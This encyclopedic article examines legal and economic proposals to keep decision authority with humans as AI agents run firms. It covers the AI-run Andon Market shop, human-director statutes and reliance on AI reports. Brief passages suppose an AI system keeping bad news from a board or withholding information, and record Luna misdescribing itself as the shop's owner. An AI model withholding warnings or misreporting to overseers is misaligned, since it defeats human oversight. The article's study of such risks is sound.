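# Proposals to reserve decision authority for humans in organizations staffed by AI

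## What does it mean to reserve a decision for a human?

Reserving a decision for a human means that only a person may make or approve it. Such rules are old. Only a licensed professional may prescribe certain drugs, for example, and in some places only a human may sit on a company's board. The rules have drawn new interest because of AI agents, which are AI systems that take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. As agents take over more of the work of firms, government agencies and armed forces, lawmakers, researchers and companies have proposed reserving certain posts, acts and decisions for humans. Their proposals differ considerably in what they reserve. Critics doubt that a human signature adds much when a machine has done all the work behind the decision.

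An AI-staffed organization is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI agents do most of the work, including some of the management. One gift shop is a small, unusually well-documented example.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses, signed a three-year lease on premises in San Francisco. It then gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. Luna works through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card, and the employees do the work that has to be done in person. Reporters who visited for Axios' *We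 visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves.

People still approve some decisions at Andon Market, although Andon Labs describes the premise of its shops and cafés as zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). Luna, the language model running the shop, listed decisions that no human had approved beforehand in *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's second week. They included orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to staff schedules. But in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it sends large capital spending, policy shifts and changes of opening hours to a "board" of people at Andon Labs for sign-off, which is a recorded human approval required before an action may proceed. These statements deserve some caution because they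 are a language model's account of its own situation. In the same interview, Luna wrongly called itself the shop's owner and apologized for having promised to phone the reporter back, since it cannot make outgoing calls.

The arrangement was first seriously tested in August 2026, when an employee had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal warning, but it then lost the employee handbook from its working memory and let the lateness pass for weeks. People at Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reported that Luna recommended first a formal warning and then a dismissal, and that a human team reviewed the recommendation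 before acting on it. Luna also advised that a person hold the conversation with the employee, Pirate Wires (2026) reported.

Andon Labs said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. Legally, the lab fired the worker. It employs everyone who works at the shop, on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. Who actually made the decision is less clear, because the lab's staff raised the matter, the agent gave a verdict, and the staff could have overruled it. The seafood order is a simpler case. Andon Labs could have forbidden it, but by Luna's account nobody there looked at it before it went through.

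### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what happens. Suppose a head of purchasing proposes contracts that only his manager can approve. He tells her that one supplier is the best of the five he looked at, and she has seen none of the bids. If she refuses, she must either pick one of the others blind or go without the parts. Both are probably worse than signing, so she signs. She has the formal authority, but he has the real authority because his recommendation effectively determines her choice.

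Their model makes the point exact. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until somebody studies them, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would want to choose at random. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If she knows, she picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If only he knows, he recommends his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If neither knows, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is then

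E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her own investigation in time and effort.

Suppose she fully understands one proposal in ten and he fully understands nine in ten. His choice prevails 81% of the time, hers 10%, and in the other 9% nothing happens. If their interests agree only halfway (α = 0.5), signing what she cannot check yields 0.505B before subtracting the effort of her own investigation, compared with 0.1B if she refuses everything she cannot check. A sensible person in her position would therefore rubber-stamp proposals, approving them without forming her own judgment. Telling her to take the job more seriously will not change that unless she also gets more time or better information.

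The same formula implies that the better her subordinate is, the less reason she has to read what he sends her. Her gain from a small increase in her own chance of knowing is proportional to (1 − eα)·B, which is 0.55B with the numbers above. If the subordinate knows the answer 99% of the time and his interests match hers at 0.95, it falls to about 0.06B, roughly a ninth as much. If this carries over to AI agents, as seems likely, people will check least where the agents are most reliable, and will have stopped checking by the time a rare bad proposal arrives.

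Aghion and Tirole also worked out what shifts real authority to subordinates while the superior keeps formal authority. Superiors lose real control when they have too much to oversee, must respond quickly, or share oversight with several others. AI agents plausibly worsen the overload and the time pressure. For example, Luna, a single agent in one shop, reports making dozens of decisions a day and works through the night.

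In the model, a main reason to give away formal authority is that a subordinate searches harder for good projects when he knows his boss cannot overrule him. This part of the theory applies less well to AI, because software does not obviously need that encouragement. A firm that keeps the veto with a human may therefore give up less than it would with a human subordinate. Humans can still push an AI to decide more on its own. Luna said in the Sherwood News interview that a board member reprimanded it early on for referring too many pricing and inventory questions upwards, and told it to do the analysis and make the decision.

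### What the proposals reserve

The proposals sort into four groups, according to whether they reserve an office, an act, a decision or the right to operate at all.

A human-officer rule reserves an office by requiring a natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company or other legal entity) to hold a named post, such as director or compliance officer. That person owes duties in the post, and courts and regulators can question, fine or ban them.

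Other rules reserve an act, such as sealing an engineering drawing, for people with a licence. Licence holders are trained to spot a bad drawing and could lose their careers for sealing one.

Sign-off rules reserve decisions for a human, usually those above some threshold of money, danger or effect on a person's life, so that someone sees them before anything irreversible happens. California's "No Robo Bosses" bill proposed such a rule. According to Fortune (2025), it would have required employers to have human oversight when promoting, demoting, disciplining or firing workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

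Licensing reserves for humans the decision to let a firm operate. A firm run mainly by AI would need permission to exist or to trade, and a regulator could attach conditions and withdraw the permission if the firm broke them. Bills in Delaware and Argentina deal with such firms.

These proposals would have different effects at Andon Market, a gift shop. A human-officer rule would change almost nothing there, because the shop belongs to Andon Labs, a company with human founders. A sign-off rule for dismissals would have required roughly what the lab did anyway. Neither rule would have covered the routine decisions about orders, prices and schedules, during which the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, a loss the lab's chief executive attributed to Luna's lenient management. Only a licence could cover the whole arrangement, and it would make a regulator responsible for judging how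 an AI runs the shop.

### Why keep people in the structure at all

Familiar reasons to reserve decisions for humans include people's ability to catch mistakes and victims' desire for somebody to hold responsible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the more ambitious argument that institutions serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them.

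On their account, people steer large institutions openly, by voting, striking or taking their money elsewhere. They also steer them without trying, because states need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers with wages to spend. Labour receives around 60% of US national income and consumers account for around 70% of spending, so an economy that ignored human wants would soon run short of workers and customers. Governments face a similar limit because officials apply the law with some discretion, soldiers can refuse an order, and even a dictator needs the police to stay loyal.

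If AI systems replace the people, this second kind of steering disappears. The open kind weakens too, since a strike has little force when the employer can replace the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition is enough to cause this, even if the AI systems plot nothing. A firm or ministry that insists on close human oversight is slower and more expensive than a rival that does not, and falls behind. They expect the losses to compound, because companies that no longer need workers can use their money to influence the governments that might have protected those workers.

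The closest historical parallel in the paper is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar revenue instead of taxes and so has less need to listen to its citizens. The parallel is suggestive, but even these states need human police and civil servants, so they test only a mild version of the idea. Norway does not fit a strong version of the idea well. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built in time can outlast the dependence that helped produce them. That would be a reason to write the rules early. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed a society that does not rely on human labour. A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), adds that gradual scenarios like this one assume that technological progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines.

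Kulveit and colleagues list remedies that include laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI autonomy in particular domains, and restricting AI's ownership of assets or participation in markets. They also list progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, which could pay for human participation in important sectors, and social norms against AI that is too autonomous or not accountable enough.

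Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that each limit gives up something of value, and that the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it, either by breaking the rule or by following its letter but not its purpose. A country that keeps the limits when others do not may fall behind, and the most powerful economies would then be those whose populations have the least say. The limits therefore depend on international coordination, which would have to hold under pressures they expect to grow. They conclude that such measures "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps", perhaps useful on the way to a more durable solution.

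On this theory, institutions stayed responsive because they needed a great many people, any of whom might refuse, leak or quit. Another difficulty is that a human-officer rule preserves only one of them. A ministry with a human minister and ten thousand AI agents under her would fully satisfy this rule but lose nearly everything the theory values. Requiring sign-off from many officials would preserve more of it but cost more.

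### When the signature is empty

The main objection to all four kinds of proposal is that a human can hold the reserved power without deciding anything. Kulveit and colleagues describe a government in which politicians still pass the laws, but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Humans still hold every formal power but, like the purchasing manager, may decide little themselves. If human sign-off usually becomes a formality like this, the rules provide only delay and someone to blame, and they may do harm by reassuring everyone else.

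Defenders can reasonably reply that formal authority keeps some value even when its holder seldom uses it, because she can still reverse a decision if she finds out that something is wrong. The law can also give her a reason to check. If she is personally liable for a bad project, an hour of checking is worth more to her than it was in the example above. Andon Labs was the legal employer in August, and its staff did review the dismissal.

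Both sides are making claims about how people behave, so evidence could settle much of the dispute. The question is whether human approval changes what happens, and whether it does so when it should. Approval rates are a poor guide, because someone who approves 99 proposals in 100 may be inattentive or may have an excellent subordinate. Some studies of rubber-stamping use a more revealing test, in which reviewers are given a proposal that the experimenter knows is bad. It also matters whether the reviewer could realistically refuse, and whether she knew anything beyond what the proposer told her. The staff at Andon Labs knew about the lateness before Luna recommended anything, but if they had been asked to approve the tinned seafood, they might have had only Luna's word that the shop needed it.

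## Must company directors and officers be human?

Delaware, Germany and India require all company directors to be human, and the United Kingdom requires at least one to be. Officers often do not have to be human. Directors sit on the board, which has the legal power to manage the company, and the board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to run it from day to day.

### What the statutes require

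Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(b) of the state's *General Corporation Law* requires every corporation to have a board of at least one member, "each of whom shall be a natural person". Section 142, on officers, has no such requirement. It leaves their titles, duties and selection to the bylaws and the board, provided that someone can sign the company's documents and record its meetings. A Delaware board could probably name an AI agent chief executive without breaking either section. The agent would owe no legal duties, because software is not a legal person.

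Section 141(a) leaves a less obvious opening. It lets a company's founding certificate give the board's powers to some other "person or persons", without the word "natural". Another company could presumably exercise those powers, and AI agents could run that company.

The UK rule is weaker because section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006, Part 10* (2006) requires only one natural person among the directors, and has no equivalent for managers below the board. The other directors may be companies, but one company cannot be the sole director of another, according to an official note to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006). If a company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one within one to three months. Ignoring the order is an offence punishable by a fine.

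Parliament voted to tighten this in 2015. A provision headed *Requirement for all company directors to be natural persons* added section 156A to the Act, which would require every director to be human and make any other appointment void. More than eleven years later, the ban is still not in effect. Ministers brought the section into force in March 2024 for limited purposes only, and Companies House, the companies registrar, gives no date for the rest in its transition plan, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (updated August 2026). In September, the law firm Mishcon de Reya still listed the timing as unclear in *Companies House reform* (2026).

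When the ban begins, the government intends to still let a UK company sit on another company's board if all its own directors are human and have proved their identity. That would allow one company between the board and a human being, but not a chain of them. Since November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity, which makes it harder to fill the required seat with an invented person. An unverified director commits an offence by acting, but the acts remain valid.

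German stock corporations have a management board and a supervisory board that oversees it. Under section 76(3) of the Stock Corporation Act (official translation on the legal database juris), only a natural person with full legal capacity can serve on the management board. That board consists of the company's top executives, so the rule covers people whom Delaware law would treat as officers. *§ 6 Directors*, the equivalent provision for German private companies, also requires directors to be natural persons.

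Section 149 of India's Companies Act 2013, reproduced in the Income Tax Department's *Company to have Board of Directors* (2013), requires a board "consisting of individuals as directors". Under *Section 2(53) manager*, anyone who manages substantially the whole of a company under the board's direction must also be an individual. The Act's definitions of chief executive and chief financial officer do not use the word "individual", but a chief executive with that much control would probably count as a manager and so have to be an individual.

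### Why the rules exist

The UK drafters were worried about companies serving as directors, and the 2015 provision is headed "Corporate directors". When one company is the director of another, outsiders may struggle to find out who is in charge. Companies House says its reforms are meant to make companies more transparent and disrupt economic crime. An Austrian handbook from Verlag Österreich gives the more basic reason that legal entities are barred from running a private company because a company can act only through natural persons.

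A human director also gives the law someone to punish. Germany's *Stock Corporation Act*, in LawEuro's translation, bars people from the management board for five years after certain convictions, including delaying an insolvency filing and giving false information about a company. The ban means lost income and a damaged career for a human executive, but it would mean nothing to an AI agent, and the agent's owner could quickly install a different model.

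In the 2026 column *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, Jain argues that the legal obstacles to AI directors in India go beyond the word "individuals". At least one director must have lived in India for 182 days, and every director needs an identification number tied to the national identity system. Directors must also act in good faith and use independent judgment, which Jain takes to require a mind. Indian courts convict companies by finding a guilty state of mind in the people who direct them. If an AI system were the director, Jain argues, courts would have no such state of mind to find and nobody to imprison.

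The objection that an AI has no mind is weaker than the objection that it can't be imprisoned. A company has no mind either, yet UK law lets companies serve as directors, and courts attribute to them what their people knew and intended. A legislature could attribute an AI agent's decisions to its operator in much the same way. It would be much harder to find a substitute for the threat of disqualification or jail, which deters directors because they have lives outside the company to protect.

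### AI systems with board seats

Companies have nonetheless announced AI board members and executives. The best-known cases look less dramatic once their legal status is clear.

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture fund, gave a board seat to VITAL, a program that analysed investments. Hong Kong law lets companies fill some seats on a private company's board, but VITAL was neither a company nor a human, so it could not legally be a director or cast a valid vote. The fund's managing partner later described it as having observer status. According to Jain, however, he also said the fund would make no investment without VITAL's sign-off. If the fund kept to that, VITAL could veto investments, which gave it more real authority than many human directors have. The evidence comes mostly from the fund's own announcement and interviews, which do not establish how often, if ever, VITAL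 stopped a deal the humans wanted.

In 2024, Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC) added an AI system, Aiden Insight, to its board as what IHC described as a non-voting observer. An observer is not a director, so the appointment would not conflict with a rule requiring directors to be natural persons.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for individuals, so the vote's legal force is doubtful, which would matter if SKAI ever broke a tie. The announcement shows that the fund intended to let SKAI vote, but it is poor evidence of what influence SKAI has had.

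In 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese video game company, named a "virtual humanoid robot" called Tang Yu rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. The post was managerial, and Tang Yu had no seat or vote on the board. In the same announcement, NetDragon described Tang Yu as a data hub and analytical tool that would support decisions.

None of the four could owe a director's duties or pay damages for breaching them. VITAL is the most interesting because its reported power came from a promise by the humans around it, and a rule requiring directors to be natural persons would not have applied to that promise.

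### Should the law allow artificial directors?

In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li argues for changing the law so that AI agents can serve as independent directors, the board members who are supposed to have no ties to management. A fiduciary is someone who must act in another's interest, as a director must for the company. Under Li's proposal, AI agents would hold a minority of board seats and have a status somewhere between that of a human fiduciary and that of a tool. *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) reviews the argument.

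Li bases the argument on the weaknesses of human boards. Directors may put their own interests ahead of the shareholders', those who are nominally independent may not be so in practice, and the quality of their work varies. An AI agent has no friendship with the chief executive or seat on another board to protect. Li's proposal builds on an earlier one by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson to let specialist firms provide board services.

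Li accepts that this would require new law. Legislatures would have to stop requiring all directors to be natural persons, while keeping a minimum number of humans. They would also need to set the artificial directors' terms and voting rights, and let shareholders sue those directors. The duty of care would cover the quality of the training data and how the company selects and evaluates the system, and the system's output would have to meet established standards of conduct. The duty of loyalty would require impartial developers and varied data. Li also answers objections, including hidden bias, opaque reasoning, the loss of human moral judgment, and the risk that human directors defer too much to the machine.

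The harder objection is that a duty does not bind an agent that has nothing to lose. Suppose an artificial director votes for a disastrous merger after overlooking an obvious flaw, and the shareholders sue it and win. They cannot collect from software that owns nothing. If the supplier or an insurer pays, the supplier has a reason to build a better product, but then the law is disciplining the supplier rather than the director. Bainbridge and Henderson's proposal avoids this problem, because a board-services firm can have capital and a reputation of its own.

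Defenders of Li's idea can reasonably reply that independent directors of US public companies almost never pay damages themselves, since insurance or the company usually covers them. Delaware already lets corporations secure the fidelity of officers and agents with a bond, and a legislature could require something similar for an artificial director. The reply is weaker for the non-financial penalties of disgrace, disqualification and prison, because insurance cannot protect a human from them and an AI agent does not face them in any comparable form.

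The independence argument is also weaker than it looks. If management chooses the supplier and writes the system's instructions, the artificial director could be less independent than the human it replaced. Heminway is not persuaded to seek an AI colleague on any board, but asks how much Li's artificial fiduciaries differ from the AI tools directors already consult. The main difference is that an artificial fiduciary would have a vote. A minority director's vote decides the outcome only when the other directors are split, and shareholders would especially want someone to be accountable for those decisions.

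### The limited liability company

A business can avoid the natural-person rule by choosing another legal form. A limited liability company (LLC) protects its owners from the firm's debts as a corporation does, but the owners arrange its management largely by private contract, called the operating agreement. Delaware's LLC statute requires no board and allows any "person", including a company or a trust, to be a manager. An AI agent is not a person under the statute's definition, so it cannot be a manager itself. But a company run by the agent could be, or the operating agreement could commit the LLC to follow the agent's output.

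Flexible forms of this kind are also common outside the United States. Vanney (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence within Corporate Structures*, traces one family of them from France in 1994 to Argentina and Colombia, and reports that it accounts for about 98% of new companies in Colombia. Vanney then considers whether Argentine shareholders' freedom to design their company allows them to appoint AI to its offices.

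Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, took the American form to its limit in 2014 with the "zero-member LLC". It works as follows:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must act as a particular piece of software determines, and transfers the software and some money to the LLC.
3. The agreement provides that the LLC will continue to exist if its last member leaves.
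4. She leaves. The LLC now has no owner, but it can still hold property, make contracts and go to court, and the software determines what it does.

The LLC is the legal person, and the software controls it through the operating agreement, so no court or legislature has to recognize the software as a person.

The most direct objection is that, under LLC statutes, a company generally dissolves when it has no members left. In Delaware, someone normally has 90 days to join the company and prevent this. Bayern answers that in some states this is only a default, which the operating agreement can override. Two LLCs could also become each other's sole member, so that neither is without one. A judge might well reject either arrangement on the ground that legislatures wrote these statutes for people doing business together. The agreement would also be an odd one, because once its only human party had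 left, nobody could amend it when the software failed.

There are also practical obstacles, such as banks asking which humans own or control an account holder. GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not even start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Her remark does not defeat Bayern's construction, which begins with a human founder, but it suggests that officials do not regard the existing form as ready for AI owners or founders. Delaware's later proposal for a separate AI-managed entity, the AIC, suggests the same.

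If such firms did appear, victims could claim only against the LLC's assets. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) warns of a related problem, that AI businesses with no traceable owner could escape tax and undercut rivals that pay it. Fagan proposes giving ownership to whoever first takes control of the software, and paying bounties where nobody would otherwise do so.

The zero-member LLC is probably too risky for anyone with serious money at stake, because it might be dissolved. It is also unnecessary, since a founder who stays on as the sole, passive member can give the software nearly as much autonomy without that risk. The more important gap is therefore the ordinary LLC whose human owner never supervises it.

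### Can the law reach the people behind an AI?

Company law has long dealt with people who control a company without holding the office. A de facto director is someone who acts as a director without a valid appointment. The UK Act supports this concept by defining "director" to include anyone occupying the position, "by whatever name called". Section 251 defines a shadow director as a person on whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to act. Directors' general duties apply to shadow directors as far as they can apply. India's definition of "officer", which Tax Management India's *Officer* reproduces, similarly includes anyone whose instructions the board habitually follows.

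An AI agent cannot be a shadow director, because it is not a person. Whether the law reaches someone behind it depends on whose instructions the board is really following. Suppose the owner of a small company sets an agent's goals, has it send orders to two compliant directors, and changes its settings when he dislikes the results. A court could quite easily treat the agent as his means of communication and him as the shadow director. The directors would remain liable as well. (People who lend their names in this way, nominee directors, raise problems of their own.)

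The law is much harder to apply to the model's supplier. The supplier may serve thousands of companies and know nothing about this one, so the agent's orders are not the supplier's instructions in any ordinary sense. The UK definition also exempts advice given in a professional capacity. That exemption was written for human advisers, but a supplier would no doubt argue that its product does the same job.

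Corporate groups have a clearer exemption. Under section 251(3), a parent company does not become a shadow director for the purposes of the general duties merely because its subsidiary's directors habitually follow its instructions. A parent could therefore run an AI agent that directs twenty subsidiaries, each with a human board that follows the agent's instructions, and that alone would not make the parent owe those duties to any of the subsidiaries. The subsidiaries' human directors would still owe the duties.

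## What may a human board not delegate, and may it rely on AI reports?

A board can delegate almost all the work of running a company to other people or to AI agents, but it must vote on a few decisions itself. Delaware law protects directors who, when they vote, rely in good faith on what others tell them. That protection probably does not cover a report that comes from an AI agent alone, but it probably does once a competent human officer has checked the report and presents it as her own.

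### What only the board can do

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code requires a company to be managed either by its board or by others under the board's direction. Boards of large companies meet only a handful of times a year and nearly always delegate management to others. Those others can include AI agents, which could set prices, negotiate contracts and hire staff.

The limits on delegation are clearest in the rules on committees. A board may give a committee of its members most of its powers. But no committee may change the bylaws, or approve or recommend anything that the statute requires shareholders to vote on, except the election or removal of directors. Shareholders must vote on most mergers, changes to the founding certificate, the sale of substantially all the company's assets, and dissolution. If a committee of directors cannot do these things, an officer or an AI agent presumably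 cannot either. The Delaware Supreme Court also held in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) that a board cannot pass a merger on to the shareholders without deciding for itself.

The formalities are light, however. Directors can act without meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically. A director can also sign a consent in advance that takes effect when some event occurs within 60 days, and that event could conceivably be an AI agent finishing its analysis. Despite section 141(a), section 122(18) of the Delaware Code also lets a company make contracts with its shareholders that require a shareholder's consent before the company acts. A founder could hold such a veto and let an AI agent decide when to use it.

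British law is more concerned with how directors decide. Section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires each director to exercise independent judgment. According to the official *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006), directors may not subordinate their powers to the will of others, "whether by delegation or otherwise", unless the company's constitution authorises it. The law firm RPC explains in *Oscars 2026* (2026) that directors can take advice if they judge for themselves whether to follow it. A board that followed all of an AI agent's recommendations without thinking about them would probably breach this duty, even if they were all sound. But the exception for what the constitution authorises is wide. Shareholders could presumably write into the constitution that directors must follow the agent on a matter such as pricing, and the directors would then satisfy section 173 by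 obeying, though they would still owe a separate duty of care.

### The two-hour sale

*Van Gorkom* is the leading case on how carefully directors must decide. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, was nearing retirement when he privately proposed selling the company to the financier Jay Pritzker at $55 a share. The shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had based the $55 on what a buyer could finance with borrowed money, which was a poor measure of the company's value.

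Van Gorkom called the directors together on a Saturday, without telling most of them why, and spoke for twenty minutes. The merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study. The chief financial officer said $55 was at the low end of the fair range, and nobody asked him why. The board approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, still without having read it.

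The Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent and held them liable for damages. They were experienced and knew the business, and the premium over the market price was large, but they had no sound information about the company's value and had not asked for any. The court added that they did not need an outside valuation, since insiders can often do the work better.

### Does an AI-written report count?

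Section 141(e) "fully" protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information or reports from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors may also rely on "any other person", provided that they reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise and that the company chose the person with reasonable care.

An AI agent is not legally an officer, an employee or any other kind of person. The law firm OGC concludes, in guidance published on Mondaq, that directors can therefore rely on an AI's output only through the humans who use and validate it.

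There are two possible ways around this. The first is to treat the AI agent's output as a company record, since the statute does not require records to have a human author. That plausibly covers a sales ledger the agent keeps, but it would be a stretch to call a valuation a record merely because the agent saved it on the company's server, since any report would then qualify. The second is to treat the agent's supplier, which is a legal person, as the expert. This could work if the supplier sells valuations and takes responsibility for them, but it is much less plausible if the supplier licenses a general-purpose model and disclaims responsibility for its accuracy.

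If a court got past this point, expertise might be fairly easy to show, because a good agent may value companies better than many bankers do, and the directors could point to its record on similar work. Careful selection would be harder to show. Someone should have tested the agent on past deals, and again after the supplier changed the underlying model.

The law professor Pierluigi Matera writes in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that good faith requires directors to make a real effort to validate and supervise an AI system, and to reconsider relying on it when circumstances change. He says they don't have to understand how the model works internally.

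Once reliance qualifies, shareholders find it hard to attack. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Brehm v. Eisner*, decided in 2000, Disney's board had approved an employment contract for its president, Michael Ovitz, on the advice of a pay expert. Neither the expert nor the directors had added up what his severance could cost. The court still presumed that the board had relied properly, and listed what shareholders would have to show:

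- the directors did not actually rely on the expert
- they relied on the expert in bad faith
- they could not reasonably have believed the advice was within the expert's competence
- they were to blame for a careless choice of expert
- the missing information was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said
- the decision was so bad that it amounted to waste or fraud

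A director's own knowledge can also weaken the protection. Perkins Coie, a law firm, describes a 2004 case in which a Delaware court refused to let a director with investment-banking expertise rely on a banker's opinion that a price was fair.

A human officer can solve the "person" problem by adopting the AI's report, but she has to know what she is adopting. If the chief financial officer has redone the agent's calculations and can answer questions about them, the report is hers and section 141(e) applies as usual. If she forwards it unread, she is in Van Gorkom's position. The court said that a report must merit "good faith, not blind, reliance", and it refused to treat his talk as a report under the section because he did not know the main terms of the agreement he was describing.

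The officer also takes on some risk, because Section 141(e) protects only directors and, as Matera notes, a Delaware court has extended the duty of oversight to officers within their own areas. The officer may therefore have more reason than the directors to check the agent's work.

### Reading the accounts and watching the company

Directors cannot rely on even a careful officer's word for some documents. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that classed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion. The judge called the directors "intelligent, experienced and conscientious" and accepted that they could leave the preparation of the accounts to others, but held that each director had to read the accounts,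 understand them and compare them with what he already knew about the company. The directors knew about the debts, or should have, so a careful reading would have exposed the errors. The same reasoning would apply to accounts drafted by an AI agent, and reading the agent's summary would presumably not be enough.

Directors can also be liable for problems they never considered. The 1996 *Caremark* case established a duty to monitor, after a healthcare company faced a large liability for criminal violations. Directors breach this duty if they set up no reporting system, or set one up and consciously ignore it. The threshold is high. *Directors monetary liability for actions or omissions not in good faith* (2009), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, recounts that the court looked for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. The court found no such failure, partly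 because Caremark had an internal audit plan and required regional officers to approve contracts.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders can sometimes clear that threshold. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people, and according to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was critical to a company that made only food.

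A board that does have such a process is much safer. After two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's board created an aerospace safety committee, among other reforms. Shareholders sued again after a door plug blew out of one of its jets in January 2024, alleging that the board had ignored warnings and approved unsafe production targets. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claims in August 2026. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after a widely publicized event.

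AI complicates monitoring because it increasingly selects the warnings that reach the board. Matera argues that the legal standard stays the same, and that directors cannot consciously disregard a warning they never received. A system that keeps bad news from the board therefore also protects directors from liability. That protection weakens once they have reason to think the system is failing, for example because its alerts have dropped sharply or regulators are finding problems it missed. No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

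### A valuation with a hidden error

Suppose a Delaware company's AI agent values a rival at ten times the rival's annual profit. The agent reports a profit of $52 million and a value of $520 million, but it has counted twice a contract that earns $12 million a year. The correct figures are $40 million and $400 million. The company pays $480 million, which is $80 million too much. The two companies merge directly, so the full board has to approve the agreement.

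A court would first ask whether the board itself voted on the acquisition. Because the board voted, it did not improperly delegate the decision, even if the AI agent chose the target and negotiated the price.

Under *Van Gorkom*, a court would ask what the directors did before voting. Missing a buried error would not be gross negligence if they had the papers for a week and questioned a finance chief who had tested the model. It might well be gross negligence if they approved a one-page summary in twenty minutes.

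Under section 141(e), the court would ask who presented the valuation and how the company had chosen and tested the agent. It would also ask whether the error was obvious, a factor on the *Brehm* list. If the rival's audited accounts were in the same papers and showed a profit of $40 million, the directors would have trouble blaming their adviser.

The *Caremark* and *Marchand* claims would be weak, because one overpayment does not show a systematic failure of oversight. They would be stronger if internal auditors had twice told the board that the agent double-counted contracts and the board had done nothing. Even then, courts have been reluctant to treat ordinary business risk as an oversight failure.

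A British court would ask whether the directors had formed their own view of the deal. *Healey* would matter most if an Australian board later had to approve annual accounts that overstated the purchase's value.

A human-made spreadsheet caused a similar problem when the software company TIBCO agreed to a sale in 2014. The spreadsheet counted about four million shares twice, so the buyer, the board and the board's adviser, Goldman Sachs, all thought the deal was worth $4.244 billion. They learned only after signing that it was worth $100 million less. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re TIBCO Software Inc. Stockholders Litigation* (2015), the judge was troubled by the allegation that the directors had not asked how the error happened. He thought this could amount to gross negligence, but he dismissed the claim against them because TIBCO's corporate charter excused them from paying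 damages for carelessness.

Shareholders alleged that Goldman learned the buyer had relied on the wrong share count and did not tell the board, and their claim against the bank survived. Such a claim requires that an adviser knowingly took part in the directors' breach. If an AI agent had withheld the information, shareholders would need to find a human or a company that knew.

### Where the duties stop

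Clauses like TIBCO's are a response to *Van Gorkom*, which Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* describes as the only case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for lack of care. Directors' insurance premiums then rose sharply, and the legislature responded by letting companies waive such damages, which is now standard. Because the waiver covers only money, courts can still block a careless deal, but shareholders have to discover the problem before the deal closes.

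The business judgment rule protects directors further. Courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis and in good faith, and they review only how the board reached a decision unless the decision is irrational. A board could therefore receive its papers on time, question the finance chief and then adopt the AI agent's recommendation at every meeting without breaching its Delaware duties. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors would keep formal authority while the agent held most of the real authority.

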